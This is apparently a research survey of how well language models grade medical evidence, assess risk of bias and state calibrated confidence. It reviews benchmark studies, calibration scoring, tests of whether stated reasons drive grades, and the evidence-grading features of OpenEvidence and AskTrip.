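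Models do best where the article states the answer. In *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025), small GPT-5 models reached a kappa of 0.60 on whether researchers had properly randomized the patients, a question that one sentence in the methods section usually answers. They reached only 0.11 on whether missing data could distort the result, which requires a judgment about patients who dropped out and were never measured. Models do even better on checklists. *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment* reports kappas above 0.60 on every item of a yes-or-no checklist for systematic reviews.

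### Models that are too strict

In several studies, models rated the risk of bias higher than people did. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, had ChatGPT o3 assess 50 trials with RoB 2. The model rated 34% of them as high risk, compared with 22% for a panel the researchers convened and 12% in the original reviews.

A model that is too strict about single trials would lower some final grades from "high" to "moderate" and others from "moderate" to "low".

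*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' ratings of 200 trials with published ratings. Agreement (kappa) was 0.27 to 0.39 on RoB 1 and 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2. The models often failed to find a trial's public protocol, even after identifying its registration number. But using the published rating for the area that depends on the protocol barely improved overall agreement on RoB 2. The researchers instead attribute the low agreement to the models being too strict.

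*Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* suggests that the models were strict because they often compared real studies with an ideal design that would have been impractical. It also suggests that strict software could be useful as a second or third reviewer, since it may catch cases where people were too lenient.

Nyrhi's and Gandhi's groups both tested models from spring 2025, so their figures probably understate what current models can do. The environmental health paper cites a similar conclusion about newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Instant, though these are no longer the latest either.

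Other figures in this field may be too high. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies that tested models on 440 tasks. For all but one of the tasks (99.8%), the researchers did not report setting the test cases aside before adjusting their prompts. If a team keeps rewording a prompt until it does well on 100 trials, the prompt is partly fitted to those trials and may do worse on the next 100.

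### Leaving uncertain cases to people

Software can handle some ratings and defer the rest. In *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, Woelfle, Ioannidis and colleagues (2024) paired one human rater with a language model and deferred any rating they disagreed on. The table covers three tools. PRISMA checks how well a systematic review reports its work, AMSTAR checks the review's methods, and PRECIS-2 describes how closely a trial resembles everyday care.

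| Tool | One human | Best single model | Human and model, where they agreed | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89% | 70% | 89 to 96% | 25 to 35% |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 74% | 91 to 95% | 27 to 30% |
| PRECIS-2 | 75% | 55% | 80 to 86% | 71 to 76% |

Reviewers normally work in pairs, so for every 100 AMSTAR ratings, the second reviewer would look at about 30 instead of 100. For PRECIS-2, it would still be more than 70. The accuracy figures cover only the ratings on which human and model agreed, which were probably the easier ones. Even so, a model that is worse than a human reviewer can save the second reviewer time, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

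An assistant that answers a doctor in seconds can't check its grade against a human rater's. It could instead grade the evidence several times, or with several models, and show no grade when the results differ. Woelfle's group tried combining models without a human. Accuracy on AMSTAR reached 74 to 89%, but the share of ratings deferred ranged from 6% to 84%, depending on the combination. A doctor would probably accept "not graded" for one question in ten, but not for eight in ten.

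### GRADErater and what people must still decide

The GRADE Working Group is developing an official rating tool called GRADErater. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues set out seven principles for it: compliance with current GRADE guidance, transparency, human oversight, decision rules, ease of use, understandability and continuous improvement. The developers based the decision rules on official GRADE sources and had GRADE experts validate them. They plan to add generative AI features later, so the first version seems to rely mainly on the rules. Given Huang's results, starting with the rules looks right.

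A first version of the tool is online, but the developers are still evaluating its rules and interface. They will then revise it, present it to the working group and seek formal approval. Experts' approval of the rules doesn't show how often the tool's grades match a panel's, or how often its high-certainty results prove correct. A company that copied the rules today therefore could not fairly call its grades validated.

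The creators of Core GRADE are building a separate instrument. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, writes that AI can't yet replace the deliberation that GRADE requires. His list of what the reviewer must still specify or check includes:

- the exact question;
- the source for patients' risk without treatment;
- the threshold, and the smallest important difference for each outcome;
- whether an effect is so close to zero that the claim should become "little or no effect";
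- the statistical model for pooling the trials;
- the point at which flawed trials dominate the evidence;
- which subgroups to examine, and which should benefit more.

He wants the AI to justify all its key decisions so that a person can check them. He also thinks moving from evidence to recommendations is well beyond current AI, because that step involves values, costs, feasibility and fairness.

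Some of this may soon be out of date. A good model could probably choose a sensible statistical method now, and a developer could fix the cut-off for flawed trials in advance. But the threshold depends on what patients value, so even a more capable model would need someone to supply it or would have to assume one. An assistant that generates a grade in seconds has usually assumed a threshold without telling the doctor.

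### What "faithful" should mean

People who say that software grades evidence "faithfully" may mean that it matches one published human grade, agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other, applies the rules correctly, or predicts which results will survive later research.

The cholera review shows how these standards can conflict. It graded the evidence for Dukoral as high without explaining why it accepted the inconsistency between the two trials. If a program lowers the grade to moderate for inconsistency, a developer who scores it against the published grade will record an error. But a second human reviewer might well have lowered it too, and the program's grade is arguably better by GRADE's rules. Whether it predicts better depends on what the next trial finds.

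Most studies use the first standard, and its results depend heavily on whose grades the researchers choose. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the same model answers averaged 65.2% accuracy across six sets of ratings when compared with Cochrane's published ratings and 74.2% when compared with those of new reviewers.

Even a perfect program would look flawed by this standard. The 2013 reliability study implies that agreement between two single GRADE raters is about 0.5. If raters' errors are independent, a program that always gave the ideal grade would have a correlation with one rater's grades of only:

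√0.5 ≈ 0.71

The average of four raters' grades has a reliability of about 0.8, so the same program would correlate with that average at √0.8 ≈ 0.89. Developers should therefore test against the joint judgment of several raters where they can.

The second standard allows for human disagreement, but someone has to choose which people's ratings to use. Gandhi's study compared the overall ratings of the same 50 trials in several ways.

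| Who is compared | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 and the original review authors | 36% | 0.14 |
| ChatGPT o3 and the new panel | 46% | 0.23 |
| Original review authors and the new panel | 54% | 0.36 |
| Members of the new panel with one another | 70% | 0.56 |

The model's 0.23 is far below the agreement within the panel, but less far below that between two separate human teams. Nyrhi and colleagues cite 0.15 to 0.20 as typical for trained people using RoB 2, slightly below the model's result. This comparison is rough because the studies calculated kappa differently. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* similarly found agreement well above that of some human pairs but clearly below the roughly 80% that the best pairs reach. URSE's 0.44 is near the bottom of the range for individual GRADE raters, so whether it matches human agreement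 depends on which pair of raters it is compared with.

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the third standard in more than half of its assessments. URSE follows its own rules because they are written into its code, but those rules are simpler than GRADE's. Anyone who claims that software "applies GRADE correctly" should specify which rules it applies and who supplied the inputs.

The fourth standard matters most to a patient, but none of these studies tested it. Human grades predict only modestly, with an AUROC of about 0.60 in the 150 updated Cochrane reviews. Reducing the four levels to two, by merging high with moderate and low with very low, still gives 0.59, so EvidenceGRADEr's difficulty with four levels matters little by this standard.

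But software that copies human grades imperfectly loses some of their limited power to predict which results will survive. If a program agreed with the human reviewers on 75% of each group and its mistakes were random, its AUROC would fall to about 0.55. To beat human grades, software would probably have to learn directly from which results survived instead of from the grades.

Researchers could test this by running the software on the original version of each review and waiting for the update. For language models, the update would have to appear after the model's training, because otherwise the training data could contain the answer. Ongoing Cochrane reviews may soon provide suitable cases. A presentation on the website of the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, describes a planned study that would compare human, partly automated and fully automated methods while reviewers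 update their reviews.

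## Whether language models can state how well a claim is supported

Unlike users of dedicated grading tools, a doctor who asks a general assistant a question seldom supplies any studies, but may still want to know how good the evidence is. How well a language model answers seems to depend mostly on whether it is given only the claim, the studies behind it, or a finished review that already contains a grade.

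### Grading a claim without the studies

Tayebi Arasteh tested the hardest version of the task, in which models received a one-sentence clinical claim, with no study attached, and had to rate the evidence behind it as high, moderate, low or very low. Six of the 22 models produced no usable grades because they gave the same grade nearly every time or did not follow the instructions. The other 16 had a median accuracy of 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. Giving the models eight worked examples made no real difference.

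Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. Tayebi Arasteh also recorded these at the last word of each claim and trained a simple classifier on 14,425 claims to predict the grade from a weighted sum of the numbers. On 3,093 new claims, the classifier had a median accuracy of 47%. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal about the strength of evidence that they don't express.

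25% is a poor baseline for either the 47% or the 22%, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had the grade "low". A program that always answered "low" would have scored 48.5%, slightly more than the typical classifier. Measures that don't depend on how common each grade is are more informative. The classifier's median AUROC was 0.72, which is better than chance. The median correlation between the models' stated grades and the assigned grades was −0.03, which is practically no relationship.

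The classifier mostly detected vocabulary. A program that only counted words and strings of letters in each claim reached an AUROC of 0.79, higher than the classifier achieved with any model. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its AUROC fell to 0.52, about chance. The smallest model gave the best result, which would be odd if the signal reflected an understanding of clinical research. Shifting six models' activations in the direction associated with higher grades changed how certain the models sounded no more than shifting them in a random direction did.

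Another problem is that most of the labels were not based on GRADE ratings. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 came from Trialstreamer, a database of randomized trials that has no such ratings. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by the database's risk-of-bias score and labeled roughly the best quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the worst quarter "very low". A sentence such as "the drug reduced pain at six weeks" gives almost no clue to which group its trial belongs to, so an experienced GRADE reviewer would probably do badly too. The classifier could learn this scheme from thousands of labeled examples, while the models had eight at most.

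About 396 of the 513 claims graded "high" are medical reversals that still have their old grades. A model that had read about the reversal and sensibly answered "low" would lose a point. This affects few of the test claims, since only 77 were graded "high", but it makes the results for that grade almost meaningless.

The study is a good reason not to trust a grade that a small open model gives to a bare claim, but it tested no commercial model and doesn't show that models can't grade evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) asked two OpenAI models about thousands of Cochrane reviews without showing them the reviews. GPT-5 matched the evidence-quality label, out of five possible labels, 38.8% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so 32.1% of the time. But another model, GPT-4o, had assigned those labels from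 the reviews' abstracts, so some disagreements may be its mistakes.

Wang and Chen also had a model rate the evidence behind American heart guidelines from 1 to 5. Its average ratings were in the right order, at about 4.1 to 4.2 for the best evidence and 3.6 to 3.8 for the weakest, but a reader would hardly notice so small a difference. The model also rated the strength of the recommendations in roughly the right order, but their wording may have revealed their strength. For example, one recommendation uses the phrase "is reasonable" about a scan, which is the guidelines' usual wording for a moderate recommendation.

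### When the model has the studies

A fairer test gives the model the same trials that the human reviewers used. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) did this with MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. The models received the abstract or full text of each relevant study and had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. They could also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

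The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions (95% interval 56% to 68%). Every model was wrong on 53 questions. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", and they often chose "no difference" instead.

One of the missed questions was whether more infections result when schoolchildren who have been in contact with someone with COVID-19 attend school with daily tests instead of isolating at home for ten days. The only trial found a rate ratio of 0.96 for infections with symptoms, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the interval was wide. The interval includes both a 25% reduction and a 22% increase, so the trial did not show that the two policies were equally safe. The question also covered infections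 without symptoms, which the model's answer did not take into account.

Polzak and colleagues then tried a prompt that told the models to act as Cochrane reviewers, summarize each study's design and assign it a level of evidence. The models still did worse when the evidence was weaker, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. The researchers conclude that the models lack scientific skepticism. But the prompt's table, much like the Oxford levels, ranked studies by type. Most of the studies behind a Cochrane review are randomized trials, so this ranking would have done little to separate the good ones from the bad. A prompt built around GRADE's five domains might have worked better.

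Another finding by Polzak and colleagues is partly circular. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies behind a question agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41% of the time when none did. They see this as further evidence that models can't weigh weak or conflicting studies, but they measured agreement by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from each study alone. If the model misread a study then, it would presumably misread it again when given all the studies together.

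MedEvidence also tests only part of what a grade expresses, because it counts both "reduces" and "may reduce" as "lower". The benchmark includes the cholera vaccine review. Under its rules, Shanchol's one-year result (high certainty) and two-year result (moderate certainty) would have the same correct answer, so a model could get both right without distinguishing the strength of the evidence.

The models in that study are now old. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer systems on a harder task. The systems had to search the web for evidence while a filter hid the Cochrane review that contained the answer. The researchers split each answer into single facts, then scored it by combining the share of its facts that the review supported with the share of the review's facts that it included. The best system scored 0.337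 out of 1. This scoring is harsh, since a true statement counts as unsupported if the review doesn't contain it. Still, a system that misses most of a review's conclusion is unlikely to grade the evidence well.

### When a finished review is available

Many clinical questions already have a graded review, and an assistant that can search may find it. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four openly available models on 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The models could search two databases of medical papers, and each tried every question three times. They found the review in 83 to 87% of attempts.

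The models then named a certainty level within one step of Cochrane's in at least 96% of attempts. That margin is generous, because the reviewers had rated the evidence as high, moderate or low for 55 of the 65 questions, so a program that always answered "moderate" would be within one step 85% of the time. In most attempts the model was also only repeating a published grade, which is much easier than generating one.

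Models had more trouble wording the conclusion. In 19 to 33% of attempts, depending on the model, the wording did not match the certainty of the evidence, usually because it was too strong. A typical answer rated the certainty as low but then stated that the treatment "makes little or no difference" instead of "may make little or no difference". Mismatches occurred in 48% of attempts on low-certainty questions, compared with 10% on high-certainty ones. When models had read the review, 18% of their answers still overstated the finding.

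A language model marked the answers in these early results, and physicians have not yet checked its marking. Nearly half of the overstatements were unqualified claims of little or no difference, which some physicians might accept. Human reviewers make the same mistake, as the cholera reviewers did with Shanchol. The problem looks easy to fix, since ordinary code could copy the grade from the review and insert GRADE's standard verb for that grade.

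Gumus also hid the reviews and limited the search to papers published before the reviewers' own search. Average scores fell from 0.84–0.90 to 0.32–0.57, partly because the models often kept searching until they reached a limit and never answered. In a sample of 17 failed answers, 10 stated a lower certainty than the review did and 2 stated a higher one. Understating the certainty could lead a doctor to doubt a treatment that works.

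### Three ways to get a confidence figure

Model confidence may be easier to get right than an evidence grade, because it concerns only whether the model's own answer is correct. The three common ways of estimating it can give different figures for the same answer.

A prompt can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This method can be used with any model, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it may partly reflect how people usually write about confidence.

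**Token probability.** A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it gives every possible token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. For a question with four options, the probability of option *k* is:

p(k) = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all four options

If options A to D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. This works well for multiple-choice questions. A written answer can phrase the same claim in many ways, so a low probability may only mean that the phrasing is unusual. Some companies also don't show users these probabilities.

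**Agreement across samples.** The software runs the same question through the model several times and counts how often the answers agree. If 7 of 10 answers recommend the same drug, the confidence is 70%. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that this method was better calibrated than stated confidence on questions about medical images, and that no rewording of the prompt consistently helped. But repeated sampling takes more computation, and a model that makes the same mistake in all ten answers will appear certain.

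A model's stated confidence can be far from its token probabilities. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Llama model stated an average confidence of 97% on questions whose right answer the researchers had removed, while its token probabilities averaged 28%.

### How to score the figures

The average gap between confidence and accuracy, usually called the expected calibration error, measures calibration but not discrimination. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

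Suppose three assistants each answer the same ten questions and get eight right.

| Assistant | Confidence in its 8 right answers | Confidence in its 2 wrong answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 90% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| C | 99% | 99% | 0.19 | 0.20 |

For B, the Brier score is:

(8 × (0.9 − 1)² + 2 × (0.4 − 0)²) / 10 = (0.08 + 0.32) / 10 = 0.04

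B has a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated A because its confidence shows which two answers to doubt.

The Brier score also gives a model no reason to exaggerate. If an answer has a true probability *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what the model states, so the score is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

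ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about general subjects. Someone who picked at random and honestly stated 25% each time would score 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it belongs to the same generation as one of the two best. A company therefore can't assume that a smaller, cheaper version of a well-calibrated model will be well calibrated too.

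### Calibration on medical and legal questions

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked again. In the table, "confidently wrong" means the model gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of about 80% or more.

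| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidently wrong | Confidently wrong without the right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 3% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 18% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 25% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 22% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 50% | 76% |

GPT-5, the newest of the five, was well calibrated on the original questions. When the correct answer was missing from the options, it chose "insufficient information" only 19% of the time, half as often as GPT-4o, but its average confidence fell to 69%. The test is slightly unfair because the questions still contained enough information and only the options were incomplete. A human candidate might also pick the closest option and feel less sure of it.

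The researchers also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be missing. Confidence barely changed, which they describe as a failure to take in uncertainty. That conclusion seems wrong for GPT-5. No details were missing and its accuracy stayed the same, so lower confidence would have worsened its calibration.

Good calibration on exam questions may not carry over to other tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on general questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, stated about 98% confidence on average but answered about 82% of the questions correctly. In one condition, it gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence, and about 21 were wrong. If its stated confidence had been accurate, about two would have been wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition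 and mildly overconfident in the harder one.

Across the six companies, models stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers. A warning that appears only when stated confidence is below 80% would have missed these errors. No model declined to answer, but the test gave no credit for declining.

A model's confidence is also less useful on harder clinical questions. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested two small models on image questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning, and found that their confidence could not meaningfully separate right answers from wrong ones. Larger models may do better. Even so, forced-choice medical questions, where one model's confidence worked well, are probably close to a best case. An assistant's usual answer is several paragraphs long and may contain one wrong sentence among twenty right ones, so a single percentage for the whole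 answer means little.

In legal answers, too, a reader may not know whether "90% confident" refers to the citation, the rule or the outcome. The litigation forecasts by Lera and colleagues show that high confidence can be justified in law, but their software learned from tens of thousands of finished cases and predicted one of three outcomes. Its record doesn't show that a chatbot's "90%" beside a rule of landlord law is reliable.

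A developer could start with the part of a legal answer that is easiest to check, which is whether each cited case supports the point it is cited for. The assistant would state a probability that each case does, lawyers would read the cases, and the developer would calculate a Brier score by comparing the probabilities with the lawyers' findings.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the grade

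Suppose an assistant rates the certainty of the evidence for a drug as low and explains that the trials disagree. A doctor can read the trials to check whether they do. But the assistant may have chosen "low" for another reason, such as the drug's association with alternative medicine, and added a plausible explanation afterwards. The explanation could then be a poor guide to the assistant's next grade, even if the trials do disagree. One way to test whether the explanation reflects the assistant's actual reason is to change the evidence and see whether the grade changes.

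In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 MedEvidence questions and replaced the name of the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, another medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They left the trial results unchanged. The nine models often answered "uncertain" about the strange treatments when they weren't given the trial reports, but with the reports they answered much as they had about the real treatment. Even when they were prompted to be skeptical, the share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model.

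This is partly reassuring, because the answers followed the trial results rather than the treatment's reputation. But a human reviewer who read that a SIM card had helped surgical patients would stop, suspecting an error or fraud.

The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned a problem. One model wrote that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and that it had to question the article's validity. Another wrote that "SIM card" might mean some flat, possibly absorbable material. According to Mo and colleagues, the models generally accepted the evidence despite raising such doubts.

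The researchers also measured the probability of each possible answer before the model began writing. Once the trial reports were in the prompt, one answer already had most of the probability. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no meaningful difference to the results. This suggests that the models often wrote reasons for an answer they were already likely to give. Those reasons could still be good, just as a radiologist may spot a fracture at once and explain it afterwards, but they are weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

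Mo's group tracked answers, not certainty grades, and reviewers don't rate a treatment's name under GRADE. A direct test of grades would make some changes that should affect the grade and some that shouldn't. The two-year evidence on Shanchol, which the Cochrane reviewers rated as moderate certainty because the two trials disagreed, would be a convenient place to start.

| Change to the evidence | What should happen to the grade | What should happen to the reasons |
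|---|---|---|
| The Dhaka trial's risk ratio becomes 0.26, close to Kolkata's 0.24 | Rises to high | Disagreement disappears |
| Both trials shrink to a few hundred people | Falls | Imprecision appears |
| The trials measure antibodies instead of cholera cases | Falls | Indirectness appears |
| The vaccine gets a made-up name | Stays the same | Stay the same |
| The trials appear in the opposite order | Stays the same | Stay the same |

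If the grade falls when the trials are made smaller, but disagreement among the trials is still the model's only stated reason, that reason cannot explain the change. If the grade falls when only the vaccine's name is changed, something missing from the model's explanation influenced the grade. Human raters might fail some of these tests too, so a developer should give the same altered evidence to a few trained reviewers for comparison.

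The method would also work for legal assistants. A developer could change the deciding court from the state's highest court to a trial court, or add a later decision that overrules the case, and the assistant's confidence in the rule should fall. Changing the landlord's and tenant's names should have no effect.

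## Graded answers in medical and legal products

Two medical assistants began showing certainty grades to doctors in the summer of 2026. OpenEvidence gives a letter grade to the evidence behind an answer, while AskTrip, a smaller British service, rates the evidence and the answer separately. Nobody seems to have published a test of how either product's grades respond to changes in the evidence. Legal assistants mostly show links and citator flags.

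### What EvidenceGrade's letters mean

OpenEvidence announced its grading feature, EvidenceGrade, on July 10, 2026. In its press release, OpenEvidence (2026) says the method builds on GRADE and covers many questions that no formal review has graded. Daniel Nadler, the chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the software first checks whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. He said the model weighs the strength of the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they apply to the question.

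| Grade | Strength of evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Best achievable | Randomized trials, careful systematic reviews, sound studies or registries that follow patients over time, or up-to-date, evidence-based guidelines that make a strong recommendation |
| B | Moderate | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes, surrogate outcomes, or observational studies used for a treatment question |
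| C | Limited | Narrative reviews or expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
| D | Minimal | Case reports, laboratory and animal research, or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | No grade | The software could not assign one |

An "A" means that researchers used the best designs achievable for the question, not that certainty is high, even though the four main letters look like GRADE's four levels. For example, researchers can't ethically assign people to breathe a suspected poison, so a well-run study that follows exposed workers might earn an A. A GRADE panel would usually start the same study at low certainty. Both ratings are defensible, but a doctor who reads "A" probably wants to know how certain the finding is, and the letter partly describes how the study's design compares with what was feasible.

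Giving an A on the basis of a guideline is riskier. Panels often make strong recommendations on weak evidence, as Alexander's group found at the WHO. If a panel strongly recommends a drug for a deadly infection because nothing else is available, the software could give the evidence an A because the recommendation is strong. The model may catch some of these cases, since it also scores each paper's quality, but the published definition doesn't require it to check the evidence behind the recommendation.

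### What a real-time grade can miss

According to iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, OpenEvidence admitted several weaknesses when describing how it built the feature. iatroX sells a competing assistant, so it has a reason to emphasize these weaknesses, but it also credits OpenEvidence with calling the feature a "first attempt".

One weakness of EvidenceGrade is that it can score only the papers its search retrieves, whereas Cochrane reviewers try to find every study on a question. Studies with negative results may be harder to retrieve. Suppose researchers have run ten trials of a drug, and five found a benefit. If the search returns four of those five but only one of the other five, the evidence will look fairly consistent. The software could grade the retrieved trials perfectly and still give the wrong grade for the drug.

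The software may also count the same patients more than once. Researchers often publish several papers on one group of patients, and a meta-analysis in the search results may include trials that also appear there separately. Suppose a trial finds a risk ratio of 0.75 with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.02, which includes no effect. If a program treats three papers on that trial as three independent trials, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √3:

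Standard error (log scale) = ln(1.02 / 0.55) / 3.92 ≈ 0.158

0.158 / √3 ≈ 0.091

New interval ≈ 0.63 to 0.90

The interval now excludes the value for no effect, and the three "trials" agree perfectly, so the evidence no longer seems imprecise or inconsistent. EvidenceGrade may not pool results this way, but any model that rates evidence higher when sources agree could make a similar mistake.

A third difficulty is that one answer often covers diagnosis, treatment, prognosis and safety, while GRADE would rate the evidence for each separately. Fierce Healthcare describes OpenEvidence's diagram of its grading process as running from a "gradeable claim" to a final letter grade. A doctor who sees a B beside four paragraphs therefore needs to know which claim it applies to.

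No one seems to have published a comparison of EvidenceGrade's letters with the grades of independent reviewers, and outsiders would have trouble making one. Librarians are among the people best trained to check a medical search, but UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes a medical librarian, Michelle Kraft, who can't open the product because she has no NPI, the identification number for US health care providers.

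### Good evidence and wrong answers

Ten days after the launch, OpenEvidence (2026) argued in a press release headed "Grading the Evidence, Not the Answers" that the strength of the evidence determines whether a medical answer is trustworthy. It dismissed the alternative, having reviewers approve answers after the fact, as something that happens "behind closed doors".

The company is right that doctors should be able to see the evidence, but an assistant can still misreport strong evidence. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues in which OpenEvidence made dosing errors for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose. It also answered a question about managing miscarriage by summarizing research that didn't apply. The evidence for the heart drug might well deserve an A, but that grade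 would then appear next to the wrong dose.

The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* covered 11 early studies and found the same kind of error. OpenEvidence avoided inventing citations but sometimes misinterpreted the papers it cited. It did best on questions that guidelines cover and was less consistent on complex cases. The review also notes that the company keeps updating the system, so a test from last year may not describe the current version.

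Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, tested OpenEvidence with 960 prompts that asked how urgently a patient needed care. It chose the right level in 71.3% of the 449 clear cases in which it gave a recommendation. It overstated the urgency of 68.0% of the cases suitable for home care and understated the urgency of 12.5% of the emergencies. All of the understated emergencies came from prompts without objective clinical data, where it understated 25% of emergencies.

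OpenEvidence declined to choose a level for 65 prompts, all of which described a mild or routine case by its symptoms alone. Declining would have been a more useful expression of doubt on the emergencies with missing data, where its errors were most dangerous, but it never declined on those.

Most published tests of medical AI tools concern diagnosis or exam questions. In the October 2026 *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence, however, 33.1% of clinicians' questions were about treatment and 13.9% were about diagnosis. Researchers therefore know least about treatment answers, even though doctors request them most often.

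### AskTrip's two ratings

AskTrip answers questions using Trip Database, a search engine for medical research. According to Trip Database's pre-launch description of the scores, AskTrip would rate the evidence and the answer separately, each on a scale from 1 to 3, because either can be poor when the other is good. "Evidence Strength" covers study type, consistency and directness, with deductions for known flaws in the studies. "Answer Quality" covers whether the answer addresses the question, uses the evidence faithfully and draws suitably cautious conclusions.

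Trip's example question is whether 10% salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as regular petroleum jelly. The closest paper concerned a different concentration and an unrelated condition, so the evidence scored 1. The answer scored 3 because it explained that salicylic acid breaks down hardened skin and said that no study had compared the two products directly.

The example is a good argument for two ratings, but it also shows a problem with the evidence score. One product contains an active drug and the other doesn't, so they clearly aren't the same, and a trial would hardly make that more certain. A score of "1" makes this safe claim look doubtful. "Not gradeable" would be more accurate for such a question.

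Trip had planned to release the scores in early May 2026 but released them on June 25 under a new name, "Answer Confidence", as Trip Database's *AskTrip turns one today* (2026) announced. The new display also gave an overall rating with a color. This was a step backward because Trip had warned before the launch that a single rating would hide good answers based on weak evidence.

According to Trip Database (2026), a clinician asked AskTrip about radiation therapy for osteoarthritis. The answer described the evidence as limited and indirect and the treatment as investigational, but the green box beside it was labeled "Good." The clinician and a medical student took the green as an endorsement of the treatment, when it actually indicated confidence in the cautious answer.

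About a week later, Trip Database's *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score* (2026) announced that Trip had removed the overall score and its colors. AskTrip now shows "Evidence base" and "Answer quality" separately in a neutral design. This seems clearly better, though one complaint prompted the change and nobody seems to have tested whether doctors read the new version correctly. It also matters who rates the answers, because a model that rates its own answer may well repeat a misreading instead of catching it.

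Trip's blogger, who posts as jrbtrip, has since pointed out that "limited evidence" can mean three things: researchers have not studied the question, the database lacks the studies, or the search failed to find them. A doctor should respond differently to each. Searching elsewhere may settle the question in minutes if AskTrip's search missed the studies, but it is a waste of time if nobody has studied the treatment.

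The same blogger criticizes AskTrip for applying medical standards to questions that don't need them. When a user asked how sexual rights differ from reproductive rights, AskTrip's answer described the distinction as lacking thorough empirical validation, although a definition needs a clear source rather than a trial. Yet 49.7% of AskTrip's first 20,000 questions were labeled "High" or "Good", and the share was the same for the 2,433 questions mainly about matters such as staffing, ethics and policy. The mismatch between medical standards and these questions evidently didn't affect the labels, although the blogger rightly warns that the data can't show whether the answers were accurate.

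### Passing on a grade or making a new one

OpenEvidence's best argument for generating grades, made in its press release, is that graded reviews exist for only a fraction of the questions doctors ask. Human editors can extend that coverage, but slowly. Post, Connor and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinically meaningful evidence in the age of AI* that UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, has 7,600 authors and reviewers. They also argue that AI may report that a study is randomized without checking whether the researchers ran it well. UpToDate's publisher hosts the article and profits from human review, but Gordon Guyatt, who helped create GRADE, is a co-author.

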